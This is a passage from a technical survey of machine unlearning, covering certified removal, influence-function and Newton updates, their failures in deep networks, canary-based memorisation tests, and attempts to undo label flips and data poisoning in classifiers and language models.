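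For Newton updates, Heinzler and colleagues replace the worst-case curvature with the curvature that the retained data provide. The residual bound contains 1/λ², so if the data supply ten times the curvature of the regulariser in every direction, the bound falls by a factor of about 100. Their theorem covers deleted rows, but the reasoning should extend to revoked columns, because the updated and retrained models also share the corrected data, and the calculation can leave out the weight on a revoked column. This would help most on dense tables, because in word-count data some remaining word is nearly always so rare that the smallest curvature is close to λ.

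This approach adds the noise when the request arrives, so the owner does not have to choose it before training. It requires all the retained data, and Heinzler and colleagues do not resolve how to compute the retain sensitivity efficiently.

One can also fit the noise to each deletion request. In *Certified Data Removal*, the handwritten digits that needed the largest updates were oddly shaped, while typical digits needed very small updates. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, use such differences to set the noise for each row's certificate. They record how strongly each row affects the parameters at every training step, then delete a row with a few noisy gradient steps on the remaining data. In their experiments with linear models on image features, the noise needed for the same certificate varied about tenfold across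 rows.

Such a certificate holds for one fixed request, which may contain several rows, and does not directly cover a series of requests. The chosen noise level also leaks some information about the deleted row, and Benarroch and colleagues calculate this leakage separately. Their method has an advantage over Newton steps when training stops early. They point out that the remaining optimisation error can then make a Newton certificate worthless, whereas their guarantee is based on the training steps actually taken.

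### Rounding errors

All these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* considers ridge regression when an owner deletes rows one after another. To save time, the owner's system stores the matrix XᵀX and the vector XᵀY and subtracts each deleted row's contribution. Rounding errors build up in these stored sums, and checking the model against the sums does not reveal the errors.

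Rounding error can make the updated weight badly wrong even when the residual is zero. Suppose a dataset has two rows and one feature, with values 10,000 and 1 and labels 0 and 1. The sum of squares is 100,000,001, which is rounded to 100,000,000 in single precision. Deleting the first row then leaves a stored sum of 0 instead of 1. With λ = 1, solving the stored equation gives a weight of 1 with a residual of exactly zero, while retraining gives a weight of 0.5.

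*From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* addresses this by tracking a limit on how far each stored number may have drifted and adding these limits to the bound on the distance from the retrained model. Updating the supporting calculations takes on the order of d² operations per deletion, compared with d³ for inverting the matrix again. For regularised logistic regression, the check divides an upper bound on the gradient norm by a lower bound on the curvature, with all rounding in the safe direction. If the result exceeds the tolerance the owner set in advance, the system repairs the model or withholds it. In tests on simulated services, this check stopped releases that had wrongly passed under the stored equations.

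Revoking a whole column j in a ridge regression adds no new rounding error to the stored sums, because it requires no subtraction. Zeroing the column sets row j and column j of XᵀX and entry j of XᵀY to zero, and leaves every other entry unchanged. Correcting labels or selected values does require subtraction, so the stored sums can drift as they do when rows are deleted.

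## Why influence estimates go wrong in deep networks

An owner can compute both updates for a neural network as well as for logistic regression. But the derivation assumes that the loss has one minimum, that training reached it, that the Hessian is invertible there, that the correction changes the parameters only slightly, and that the computed product H⁻¹G is accurate. A deep network usually violates the first three assumptions: its loss has many minima, training does not bring the gradient to zero, and the Hessian has no inverse.

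Most of the evidence comes from deleting single training examples, because researchers mainly use influence functions to explain predictions. They estimate the parameter change Δ, predict that the loss on a test example t will change by ∇ℓ(t, θ*)ᵀΔ, and compare this prediction with the actual change after retraining.

### Comparing estimates with retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran this comparison on networks ranging from a few units to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters. After deleting an example, they continued training from the already trained parameters instead of starting from scratch, and in the image tests they ran about 6% of the original number of steps. They scored the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual effects rank the training examples in the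 same order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The smallest networks tested classified 150 iris flowers, and their Hessians could be inverted exactly. With one hidden layer of five units and weight decay (a penalty on large weights, like the regulariser in a linear model), the correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse until damping of 0.001 was added, and the correlation was only 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. In a deeper network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 improved the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

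For larger networks, they used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They took the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it, and found these rank correlations:

| Network | Digits | Digits, no weight decay | Photographs | Photographs, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
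| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, agreement declines from the smallest network to the largest on both datasets. Weight decay improved agreement for every network on the digits, but three of the five did better without it on the photographs, so it does not reliably fix the problem. Each correlation comes from one test image and 40 training images, so the lower correlations have a margin of error of roughly ±0.3.

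The correlation also depended on the test image. With an image of median loss, LeNet's correlation on the digits was 0.29 instead of 0.51, and ResNet-50's on the photographs was 0.09 instead of 0.36. For the small convolutional network, which has 2,600 parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It was much lower for training images of below-average influence, which is partly expected because examples with nearly equal effects are hard to rank.

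On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation between influence estimates and the results of retraining was below 0.15 for both test images. But when Basu and colleagues trained the same network for two more passes over the full dataset, the loss on one of those test images changed by 0.68. Deleting a single image is unlikely to have nearly that large an effect, so the comparison with retraining was too noisy to show whether the estimates were right.

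### Objections to the test

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) suspected that the validation procedure causes much of the apparent fragility. They repeated the iris experiment 50 times from different random starting points and found no significant effect of width or depth. The earlier study had reported no statistical tests.

However, unlike in the original experiment, they computed influence only for the last layer's parameters and retrained only that layer after deleting an example. With the other layers frozen, the last layer is a logistic regression on fixed features, so its loss is convex however many layers lie below it. Their result therefore provides little evidence about an update that changes every layer.

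They also object to rank correlation. In one of their examples, two networks both had a rank correlation of about 0.85, although the predicted changes in loss were close to the actual ones in one network and far off in the other. This objection weakens the evidence for unlearning. A good ranking is enough to find the most influential training examples, but an update has to move the parameters by the right amount in the right direction. Even the correlation of 0.97 on the iris data doesn't show that an update would do this.

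A third objection concerns retraining from the trained parameters. On the digits, the test loss fluctuated during this retraining, which suggests that the network left its original minimum. Like the earlier study, Epifano and colleagues found poor agreement between the estimates and retraining for the larger networks, and they could not establish exactly where the validation procedure fails. They argue that poor agreement with a faulty test is no evidence that the estimates are wrong. That is reasonable when the estimates are used for explanation, but a certificate is a promise of agreement with retraining, so an owner can't drop the comparison just because it is hard to carry out.

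### Measuring the gap in five stages

The broken assumptions had been measured separately a year earlier, by Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They began with full retraining and turned it into an influence estimate by changing one thing at a time:

1. Continue from the trained parameters instead of starting from scratch. The resulting difference is the warm-start gap.
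2. Add a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which is what damping amounts to (proximity gap).
3. Replace the training loss with one that the trained network already minimises, even if its training stopped early (non-convergence gap).
4. Replace the network with its linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic (linearisation error).
5. Solve the resulting equations with the stochastic recursion instead of exactly (solver error).

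At each stage they measured the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training data. They deleted one random example at a time, 20 per network.

| Network and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two hidden layers, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
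| AlexNet, digits | 13.4 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, digits | 7.39 | 4.87 | 8.60 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.31 |
| Small transformer, English text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The distances are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the networks produce different kinds of output. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. Treating the network as linear and solving the equations by random sampling contribute very little when only one example changes, although they seem the crudest approximations.

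Bae and colleagues also varied the depth from 1 to 15 layers and found no strong effect on any of the gaps. This agrees with Epifano and colleagues, although Bae and colleagues let all the layers change. Wider networks had less linearisation error. That doesn't contradict the earlier finding that width lowers agreement with retraining, because linearisation error is only a small part of the disagreement.

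### No unique minimum

A model with two weights shows why the starting point matters for unlearning. Suppose it predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its only training row is x = (1, 1) with label 1. Every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly, and gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (0.5, 0.5). If we then correct x₂ to 0, any pair with θ₁ = 1 fits. Gradient descent on the corrected row changes only θ₁, so it reaches (1, 0.5) if we start from the old weights but (1, 0) if we retrain from (0, 0).

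| Procedure | Weights | Loss on corrected data | Gradient residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Continuing from (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

Continued training leaves a weight of 0.5 on the second feature, which reveals that x₂ was once non-zero. The gradient residual is zero for both models, so it doesn't distinguish them. The bound ‖r‖/μ on the distance to the retrained model doesn't apply because the curvature along θ₂ is zero. Revoking the feature would at least delete θ₂ along with its input. In a deep network, weights in later layers also adapt to the old column and remain after its input is gone.

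Basu and colleagues reported that retraining from scratch and continuing from the trained parameters gave similar parameters and similar correlations. Bae and colleagues' measurements suggest otherwise, and they probably understate the problem because their retraining from scratch reused the original starting weights and, for the original length of training, the same order of batches. A certificate for a randomised training algorithm must also cover fresh random choices, which make the retrained networks differ even more.

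### Training that stops early

Engineers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. The gradient at the trained parameters is then nonzero, so further training changes the network even if the data stays the same. If retraining runs longer than the original training, this extra learning can hide the effect of deleting one example.

Bae and colleagues separated the two effects by continuing training twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and taking the difference between the results. Influence estimates agreed much better with this difference. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.69 for the clothing images and from 0.21 to 0.73 for the digits. The extra training had therefore caused much of the earlier disagreement.

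Subtracting the extra training makes sense when the aim is explanation. For unlearning, whether it makes sense depends on how the owner would otherwise have retrained the model. If the owner would also have stopped retraining early, the right comparison is another partly trained network, which neither the influence estimate nor a fully converged network matches exactly.

### A Hessian without an inverse

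Networks often contain ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit, including its bias, by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number changes no prediction. Without weight decay, the loss is therefore flat along the path traced by varying that number, and at a minimum the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for each ReLU unit in use. A unit that outputs zero on every training row adds more flat directions, because small changes to its weights don't change the training loss.

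Nearly flat directions can cause larger errors, because the update divides the gradient by the curvature. If the gradient in some direction is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.0001, the Newton step has length 100, far beyond the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate. Negative curvature is worse still, because the Newton step then moves toward a maximum.

In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of taking a Newton step on a network small enough for them to invert its whole Hessian. The network has 20,728 parameters and sorts clothing images into ten classes. They deleted a random 80% of the 60,000 training images. The first method used the pseudoinverse, which skips directions with exactly zero curvature and inverts the rest. The second added damping of 0.001, and the third was their own method, cubic regularisation.

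| Method | Length of the step | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 87.8% |
| Pseudoinverse | 3,709 | 9.5% |
| Damping of 0.001 | 839 | 8.9% |
| Cubic regularisation | 0.36 | 85.2% |
| Retraining | – | 84.9% |

With ten classes, an accuracy of 9% is no better than guessing, so the pseudoinverse and the weakly damped step destroyed the network. Cubic regularisation avoids this by adding a penalty on long steps to the quadratic approximation:

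loss after a step Δ ≈ loss now + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH′Δ + (L/3)‖Δ‖³

Here g and H′ are the gradient and Hessian on the data that remain, and 2L limits how fast the Hessian changes as the parameters move. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(H′ + L‖Δ‖·I) Δ = −g

This is a Newton step with damping proportional to the step's length, so longer steps are damped more. With the numbers above and L = 1, the step shrinks from length 100 to 0.1, whereas fixed damping of 0.001 would shrink it only to about 9. Bui and colleagues search for the damping that satisfies the equation and require it to be large enough to outweigh any negative curvature.

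If L is a valid limit, the cubic formula never underestimates the true loss, so the step cannot increase the loss on the remaining data. But the owner has to supply L, and no valid L exists for a network with ReLU units, such as the one tested, because its gradient changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on. Bui and colleagues also state that repeated steps converge to the minimiser of the loss from any starting point, but when the loss is non-convex, one can expect convergence to a local minimum at most.

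The random-deletion experiment shows that the cubic method does not fail badly, but not that it unlearns anything. On Bui and colleagues' measure of how far predictions on the deleted images differ from those of a retrained network, the original network scored 0.001 and the cubic method scored 0.002. Deleting a whole class is a better test. The cubic method reduced accuracy on the deleted class from 86% to 1.4%, compared with 0% after retraining, and overall test accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 81.3%. The version with the full Hessian took 6,355 seconds, while retraining took 61. A stochastic version took 36 seconds with similar accuracy. Bui and colleagues leave an (ε, δ) certificate to future work.

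*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids computing the inverse Hessian. The method samples many nearby settings of the weights and uses them to estimate how training data affect a chosen quantity, such as the loss on a test example. It matches the best classical estimates and scales to networks with billions of parameters. However, it is designed to explain a model's behaviour rather than to produce the new weights that unlearning needs.

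### The question that influence functions answer

Damping, early stopping and a fixed starting point all keep an influence estimate close to the network as it stands. Bae and colleagues built these restrictions into an exact definition, the proximal Bregman response function. For one deleted example z, it is the parameter vector θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (a/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

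where θₛ is the trained network, f gives its outputs and a is the damping. The middle term removes the example's contribution, and the last one keeps the weights near their present values. D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new output y lies above the tangent drawn at the old output yₛ:

D(y, yₛ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yₛ) − ∇ℓ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

For squared error ½(y − label)², this is ½(y − yₛ)², which does not depend on the label. The sum over D therefore keeps the network's outputs near their current values, whether or not those values are correct. Before any deletion, θₛ exactly minimizes this objective, no matter how early training stopped.

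Influence estimates match the proximal Bregman response function far better than they match retraining. For five networks trained on digits, the rank correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss was between 0.52 and 0.99 for the proximal Bregman response function, between −0.51 and 0.58 for continued training, and between −0.08 and 0.12 for retraining from scratch. With 20 deletions per network, correlations weaker than about 0.45 are hard to distinguish from zero, so the estimates showed no detectable agreement with retraining from scratch.

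Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile, because they accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind. The estimates can still help find the wrong labels that a correction starts from, even if they can't reliably undo the damage those labels do to a network. After assigning random labels to 10% of a set of digits, the team used the proximal Bregman response function to rank all the examples by each one's effect on its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the list was enough to find more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence estimates gave similar results.

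The definition also extends to corrections. Replace −ℓ(z, θ) with the loss on all the corrected points minus the loss on the originals, and multiply by n. The original rows' losses cancel, and apart from a constant what remains is

Σ ℓ(z̃ᵢ, θ) − Σ gᵢᵀ f(θ, xᵢ) + (na/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Both sums run over all n rows, with z̃ᵢ = zᵢ for rows that did not change, and gᵢ is the slope of row i's original loss with respect to the network's output at θₛ. The first sum is the loss on the corrected data. The second cancels the gradient left over when training stopped, and it is zero if the network fits its training labels perfectly. Even a perfect influence estimate would therefore give a network that continued training on the corrected data without moving far from its old weights. In the model with two weights, that network has weights close to (1, 0.5), although unlearning should have removed the 0.5. A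 certificate compares the updated network with one that never saw the old column, and an accurate estimate of the proximal solution does not show how close those two networks are.

### Changing many rows at once

The linearisation errors measured above are tiny, but they come from deleting one example. When Bae and colleagues deleted between 10% and 90% of the digits, the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. Feature unlearning may face the same problem, because correcting a column can change every row.

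The effect of group size is easiest to study in logistic regression, where the other assumptions hold. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) deleted groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training rows from five datasets, with 1,700 groups in each. To try to make the estimates fail, they chose groups that would change the model a great deal, such as rows that share feature values or that all push one prediction the same way. The predicted and actual effects still had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often badly wrong, and usually too small. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which even the ranking fails, so the high correlations depend on properties of the real datasets and are not guaranteed in general.

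They bounded the error of a Newton step as well. For k deleted rows, their bound is proportional to

n k² / (σ + λ)³

where σ is the lowest curvature that the data contribute. If σ is zero, the corrected residual bound for label changes, divided by λ to turn it into a distance, depends on n, k and λ in the same way. This result appeared two years before the method of Warnecke and colleagues, and it already contained the factor n that their printed bound lacks.

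Influence estimates for groups are much worse in deep networks. In preliminary tests, Basu and colleagues found correlations between 0.01 and 0.21 for groups deleted from the training data of a ResNet-18 trained on digits, and between 0.01 and 0.18 on photographs in 100 classes.

Influence estimates go wrong partly because the estimate for a group is ordinarily the sum of the estimates for its members. A total near zero can mean that no member matters or that large effects cancel. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) show in *Groups Don't Move as One* that summing amounts to replacing every member with the group's average, and that the error tends to be larger when the members differ more. When they split 10% of the digits into two clusters, the clusters often had unrelated effects, and in one example the two clusters pushed the loss on several classes in opposite directions.

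Choi and colleagues correct the estimate by accounting for the curvature lost when the rows are deleted, which is the term C, the difference between the original-data Hessian and the corrected one. They keep the original step and adjust its length, or split it into one step per cluster and adjust each length, so they don't have to invert a new Hessian. With a single step, the best length under their objective is 1/(1 − s) times the original, where s is the deleted group's share of the curvature along the step. If the group supplies a fifth of that curvature, the step should be 25% longer.

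Two clusters did better than one in all three of their models. The share of variation in the actual changes that the estimates explained (R²) rose as follows:

| Model | Rows deleted | Single step, adjusted | Two clusters, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Multilayer network, digits | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, photographs | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The "actual changes" come from the proximal Bregman response function, not from retraining, so these good figures don't show that the estimates would match a network trained from scratch. The groups were also chosen at random, unlike the data points affected by a column correction.

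Rescaling the step can still help with columns. For a correction, the scaling factor is the original data's curvature along the step divided by the corrected data's. In the ridge example, where the original-data Hessian gave a weight of 4.20 instead of 0.891, the corrected data have 4.9 times as much curvature along the step. Dividing the step by 4.9 gives a weight of 0.893. This requires one more Hessian–vector product, on the corrected data, and no new inverse. Rescaling cannot fix the step's direction, so the result will rarely be this accurate for a model with thousands of features, but if the loss is quadratic, the rescaled step never increases it.

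Another recent method, from *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026), adds a term for each pair of deleted examples to capture how their effects on the test loss reinforce or offset each other. On six combinations of data and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, its predictions tracked actual retraining without the group substantially better than the plain sum of individual influences did. When used to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, it beat earlier methods on five of seven tasks. But as Choi and colleagues point out, the method refines only the step from parameters to test loss and keeps the old estimate of the parameter change. An unlearning update based on it would therefore be the same as before.

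### More accurate products

The remaining assumption, that H⁻¹G is computed accurately, is the one that more computation can satisfy. Solver error was small in Bae and colleagues' measurements partly because they ran the recursion for 5,000 to 10,000 rounds and averaged five runs. Large networks often need a method that takes less computation. A common choice is EKFAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature with a compact formula.

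*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) compared approximations of this kind in a controlled classification task and found that a more accurate Hessian consistently gave better influence estimates. This was not obvious in advance, because a more accurate Hessian could have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reports the most favourable results for deep networks. Its preconditioned recursion uses EKFAC as the rough inverse and runs for a few hundred rounds. Across many settings, the estimates had a rank correlation of around 0.5 with the results of retraining, and averaging estimates from several separately trained networks often raised this to 0.6. For a convolutional network, the averaged estimates reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EKFAC. These correlations are well above the near-zero values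 for single deletions and show that influence functions carry information about retraining in deep networks, but a rank correlation of 0.5 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the rankings.

The same work found that directions of low curvature are essential for good estimates. Stopping the recursion early acts like extra damping and suppresses those directions. This creates a conflict for unlearning, because Newton steps along the same directions grew to lengths in the hundreds and thousands in tests by Bui and colleagues. Strong damping keeps the network working but discards part of the correction.

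Averaging over several networks doesn't transfer to unlearning either. One can average predicted changes in test loss because they all refer to the same quantity. But correcting one particular network requires a change to its own weights, and weights in the same position can serve different functions in separately trained networks.

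## Tests of feature and label corrections in neural networks

An update may remove the unwanted information even if it does not reproduce the retrained network. Warnecke and colleagues tested both updates on three kinds of neural network: a language model that had memorised a telephone number, an image classifier trained on wrong labels, and small networks for the four tabular datasets they had used with logistic regression. Their certificate covers none of these networks, so they needed another measure of success for each test.

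### Measuring what a language model has memorised

For the language model they used exposure, a measure from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018). The researcher plants a canary in the training text, meaning a sentence with randomly chosen digits, and trains the model. The next step is to rank every number that could have stood in the sentence, from most to least likely under the model. The planted number then has

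exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

Finding one of 100,000 five-digit numbers by blind guessing takes about 50,000 attempts on average. Guessing in ranked order takes as many attempts as the number's rank, so each extra bit of exposure halves the number of attempts. The most likely candidate has the highest exposure, log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6, and the least likely has 0. A random number that the model never saw has a median exposure of 1, because its median rank is halfway down the list.

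Exposure can reveal memorisation that ordinary use of the model does not. Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017" in five megabytes of financial news. Of the billion possible numbers, the trained model gave the planted one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the most likely first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so choosing the most likely character at each step would not have produced the planted number. For this reason, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) checks whether a model generates a planted code and also compares the code's likelihood with that of alternatives.

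### Removing a telephone number

Warnecke and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that retains information about earlier characters, on *Alice in Wonderland*. They added the canary "My telephone number is …! said Alice", using numbers of 5, 10, 15 or 20 digits, and repeated the sentence until it affected between 200 and 2,000 training points. When the trained model was given the start of the sentence, its most likely completion was the planted number.

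They then overwrote the digits with words of the same length, computed an update and measured exposure again. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on the corrected text.

| Digits | Highest possible exposure | Before | After fine-tuning | After either update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.6 | 43 ± 19 | 39 ± 21 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 70 ± 26 | 31 ± 44 | below 0.001 |
| 15 | 49.8 | 109 ± 16 | 50 ± 50 | below 0.001 |
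| 20 | 66.4 | 99 ± 52 | 57 ± 73 | below 0.001 |

All four starting values exceed the maximum that the definition allows for digit strings. A larger alphabet doesn't explain this, because reaching 43 bits with five characters would require nearly 400 different characters, far more than the novel contains. The excess probably comes from how rank was estimated. Ranking all 10¹⁵ numbers of 15 digits is impractical, so Carlini and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the likelihoods of a sample and use its tail to estimate exposure. They note that this estimate has no upper bound. Warnecke and colleagues sampled 10⁷ numbers for their 15-digit example, which suggests the same procedure, although they do not explain the excess. If so, a value above the maximum means that the number ranks first by a wide margin, and the conclusion that the model had memorised it still holds.

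The exposure values after the update are more doubtful. An exposure below 0.001 puts the planted number among the least likely 0.07% of candidates, which for five digits is the bottom 70 of 100,000. Warnecke and colleagues list an exposure of 0 for retraining "by design", because the number is missing from the corrected text, but a random number missing from the text should have a median exposure of 1. If the printed values are accurate, the number ranked far lower after the updates than it would after retraining. Anyone who knew that the owner had unlearned a five-digit number could then find it within 70 guesses by searching the ranking from the bottom.

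The experimental design favored exposures that were too low. For each number, the team tried three replacement phrases and kept the one with the lowest exposure, although the right target was about 1. In their 15-digit example, the three phrases gave exposures between 0.01 and 0.3, so the choice of phrase mattered a good deal. The team also used exposure to set the unlearning rate, which makes it weaker evidence when used again as the final test.

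The completions suggest another mismatch with retraining. After the digits in the book were changed to "taken", the second-order update produced a model that completed the sentence as "My telephone number is mad!" A network retrained on the corrected book would very probably answer "taken", because the new sentence appears as often as the original one did, which was often enough for the model to memorise the digits. Warnecke and colleagues consider the completion a good sign that the update did not simply write the replacement into the model. The update removed the number, as needed for privacy, but did not reproduce the retrained model.

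Fine-tuning preserved the language model's accuracy but often failed to remove the number. Results varied so widely between runs that some must have nearly erased the number and others left it firmly in place. Warnecke and colleagues attribute this variation to the order of the training data and say that more passes would not easily fix it. Fine-tuning's unreliability is their best evidence for subtracting the old gradient as well as training on the new text.

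Both updates lost accuracy as the number of changed points grew, but the loss was slight below 1,000 points. The first-order update was about a thousand times faster than retraining. The second-order update was 28 times faster, even though it ran on a CPU and the other methods ran on a GPU. It took less than 30 seconds, so retraining took less than 14 minutes. An owner who still had the book could have retrained and avoided these doubts.

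### Flipped labels in an image classifier

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. Warnecke and colleagues chose pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks, and swapped the labels of some images in each pair. A convolutional network with 1.8 million parameters reached 87% accuracy on clean labels and lost about ten percentage points on average under this attack.

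They corrected the labels in batches of 512, because a single update for all of them would have needed too much memory, and changed only the final fully connected layers. With 2,500 flipped labels, or 5% of the data, both updates and fine-tuning came close to the original accuracy. Results worsened steadily with more flips, and at 10,000 none of the three methods restored the network adequately. The number of flips did not affect sharding, which retrained every shard on corrected labels, but sharding had the lowest accuracy.

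The frozen convolutional layers limit what this kind of update can achieve, because they learned their filters partly from cats labelled as trucks, and changing the final layers doesn't alter those filters. With 10,000 flips, the procedure also takes 20 successive updates, none of which accounts for the error left by the previous one. The paper doesn't separate these two explanations.

Fine-tuning and the first-order update reached about the same accuracy, and both took around ten seconds. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer the update when the owner has the full dataset. The update's narrower advantage is that it needs only the changed images, while fine-tuning passes over all 50,000. The second-order update took 20.8 seconds. Warnecke and colleagues call this two orders of magnitude faster than retraining, but they report about 15 minutes for retraining, which makes the update roughly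 43 times faster. In another test, with 5,000 flipped labels, they enlarged the network from 1.8 million to 42 million parameters. Accuracy after the updates hardly changed, and runtime grew almost in proportion to the network's size.

Test accuracy is a sensible measure here because the owner complained that the network had become inaccurate. But it is an average over many images, so it may not show some effects that wrong labels leave behind.

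*Towards Independence Criterion in Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2024) builds on the same influence-based method but addresses removals that fall unevenly across the data, such as label flips confined to a few classes. These removals shift the data distribution, and the paper proposes detecting the shift by measuring statistical dependence between inputs and labels.

### Harder tests with poisoned data

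*MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, includes an independent label-flipping test on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Like Warnecke and colleagues' work, it assumes that the owner already knows which examples are wrong. One method maintained test accuracy with 2,500 poisoned images but not with 5,000. Results also differed considerably between flipped labels and backdoors, in which an attacker adds a small pattern to some images and relabels them so that the pattern later triggers a chosen prediction.

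Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) report the most negative result. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, they tested eight unlearning methods, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and a fairly large computing budget. None could undo every type of attack, in image classifiers or in language models, and success depended on the task. They conclude that the methods offer limited benefit over retraining. These tests involved deleting poisoned examples, so they do not directly measure corrections to features or labels that keep the examples.

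One of their attacks would make a good test of feature corrections, though. It adds a little random noise to the features of some training examples and leaves the labels alone. The noise has almost no effect on accuracy, but the researcher keeps a copy of it. To look for traces after unlearning, one computes for each affected example

I = gᵀξ / (s‖g‖)

where ξ is the noise that the example received, s is the standard deviation of its entries, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input features, taken at the clean example. If the network carries no trace of the noise, ξ is just a random vector unrelated to g, and I follows a standard normal distribution. A positive average reveals that the network learned from the noisy version. With 1,000 affected examples, an average of only 0.1 would already lie about three standard errors above zero. The test needs a single trained network,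 whereas many tests of whether a model has seen an example require hundreds of comparison models.

One could adapt it by replacing the noisy features with the clean ones, applying an update and computing I again. This would detect a remnant in a credit model as readily as in an image classifier, because the calculation works for any numerical features.

*The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that unlearning left traces of the removed data even when that data was not poisoned. Small adversarial changes to test inputs could distinguish unlearned networks from retrained ones.

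All these tests also start from a complete list of the bad examples. In practice an owner often finds only some of them, and then even retraining fails because the undiscovered poison causes the same fault in the new network, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion*. Their method, designed to generalise from a partial list, reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with the earlier method they built on. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence functions to unlearn poisoning attacks, including some that change labels and one that leaves them correct.

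### Small networks with up to 120 features removed

In the third experiment, Warnecke and colleagues replaced logistic regression with neural networks that had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and used the same four datasets. They removed or replaced up to 120 features and added no noise. As with logistic regression, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every dataset with either update.

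The preserved accuracy shows that the updates did not damage the networks, but not whether they removed the features' influence. An update that changed nothing would also preserve accuracy, and so might deleting the input units without any update, if the network hardly used them. The researchers could not use the gradient residual as a measure here, and they used no other measure of removal. An auditor would at least want to compare the updated networks' predictions with those of several retrained networks, and to check whether the remaining columns act as proxies for the removed features.

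The networks were less than five percentage points more accurate than logistic regression, and on three of the four datasets the gap was below one point. Warnecke and colleagues therefore recommend logistic regression instead of a network to owners who need a guarantee and can accept slightly lower accuracy.

### Features that are not columns

Photographs, unlike tables, have no separate column for a feature such as a person's sex. In *Don't Forget Too Much*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) criticised the influence-based method as suited mainly to tables and proposed two ways to unlearn such features from image classifiers.

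The first method requires annotations of the feature's value in each training image. It trains a "remover" network to mask images so that a second network, the adversary, can no longer infer the feature but the original classifier can still perform its task. The owner then fine-tunes the classifier on the masked images. The second method works without annotations. It trains one layer of the network to respond to distinct visual patterns separately, filters out the unwanted pattern and fine-tunes on what remains.

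Both methods replace the closed-form update with further training, and neither has an obvious retrained model to compare it with. Retraining would require corrected data, such as faces "without sex", and that data would depend on the remover used to produce it. Xu and colleagues instead judged success by the correlation between the feature and the classifier's task, by changes in accuracy, and by visualising which parts of an image affected the prediction.

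### Influence as a guide for gradient ascent

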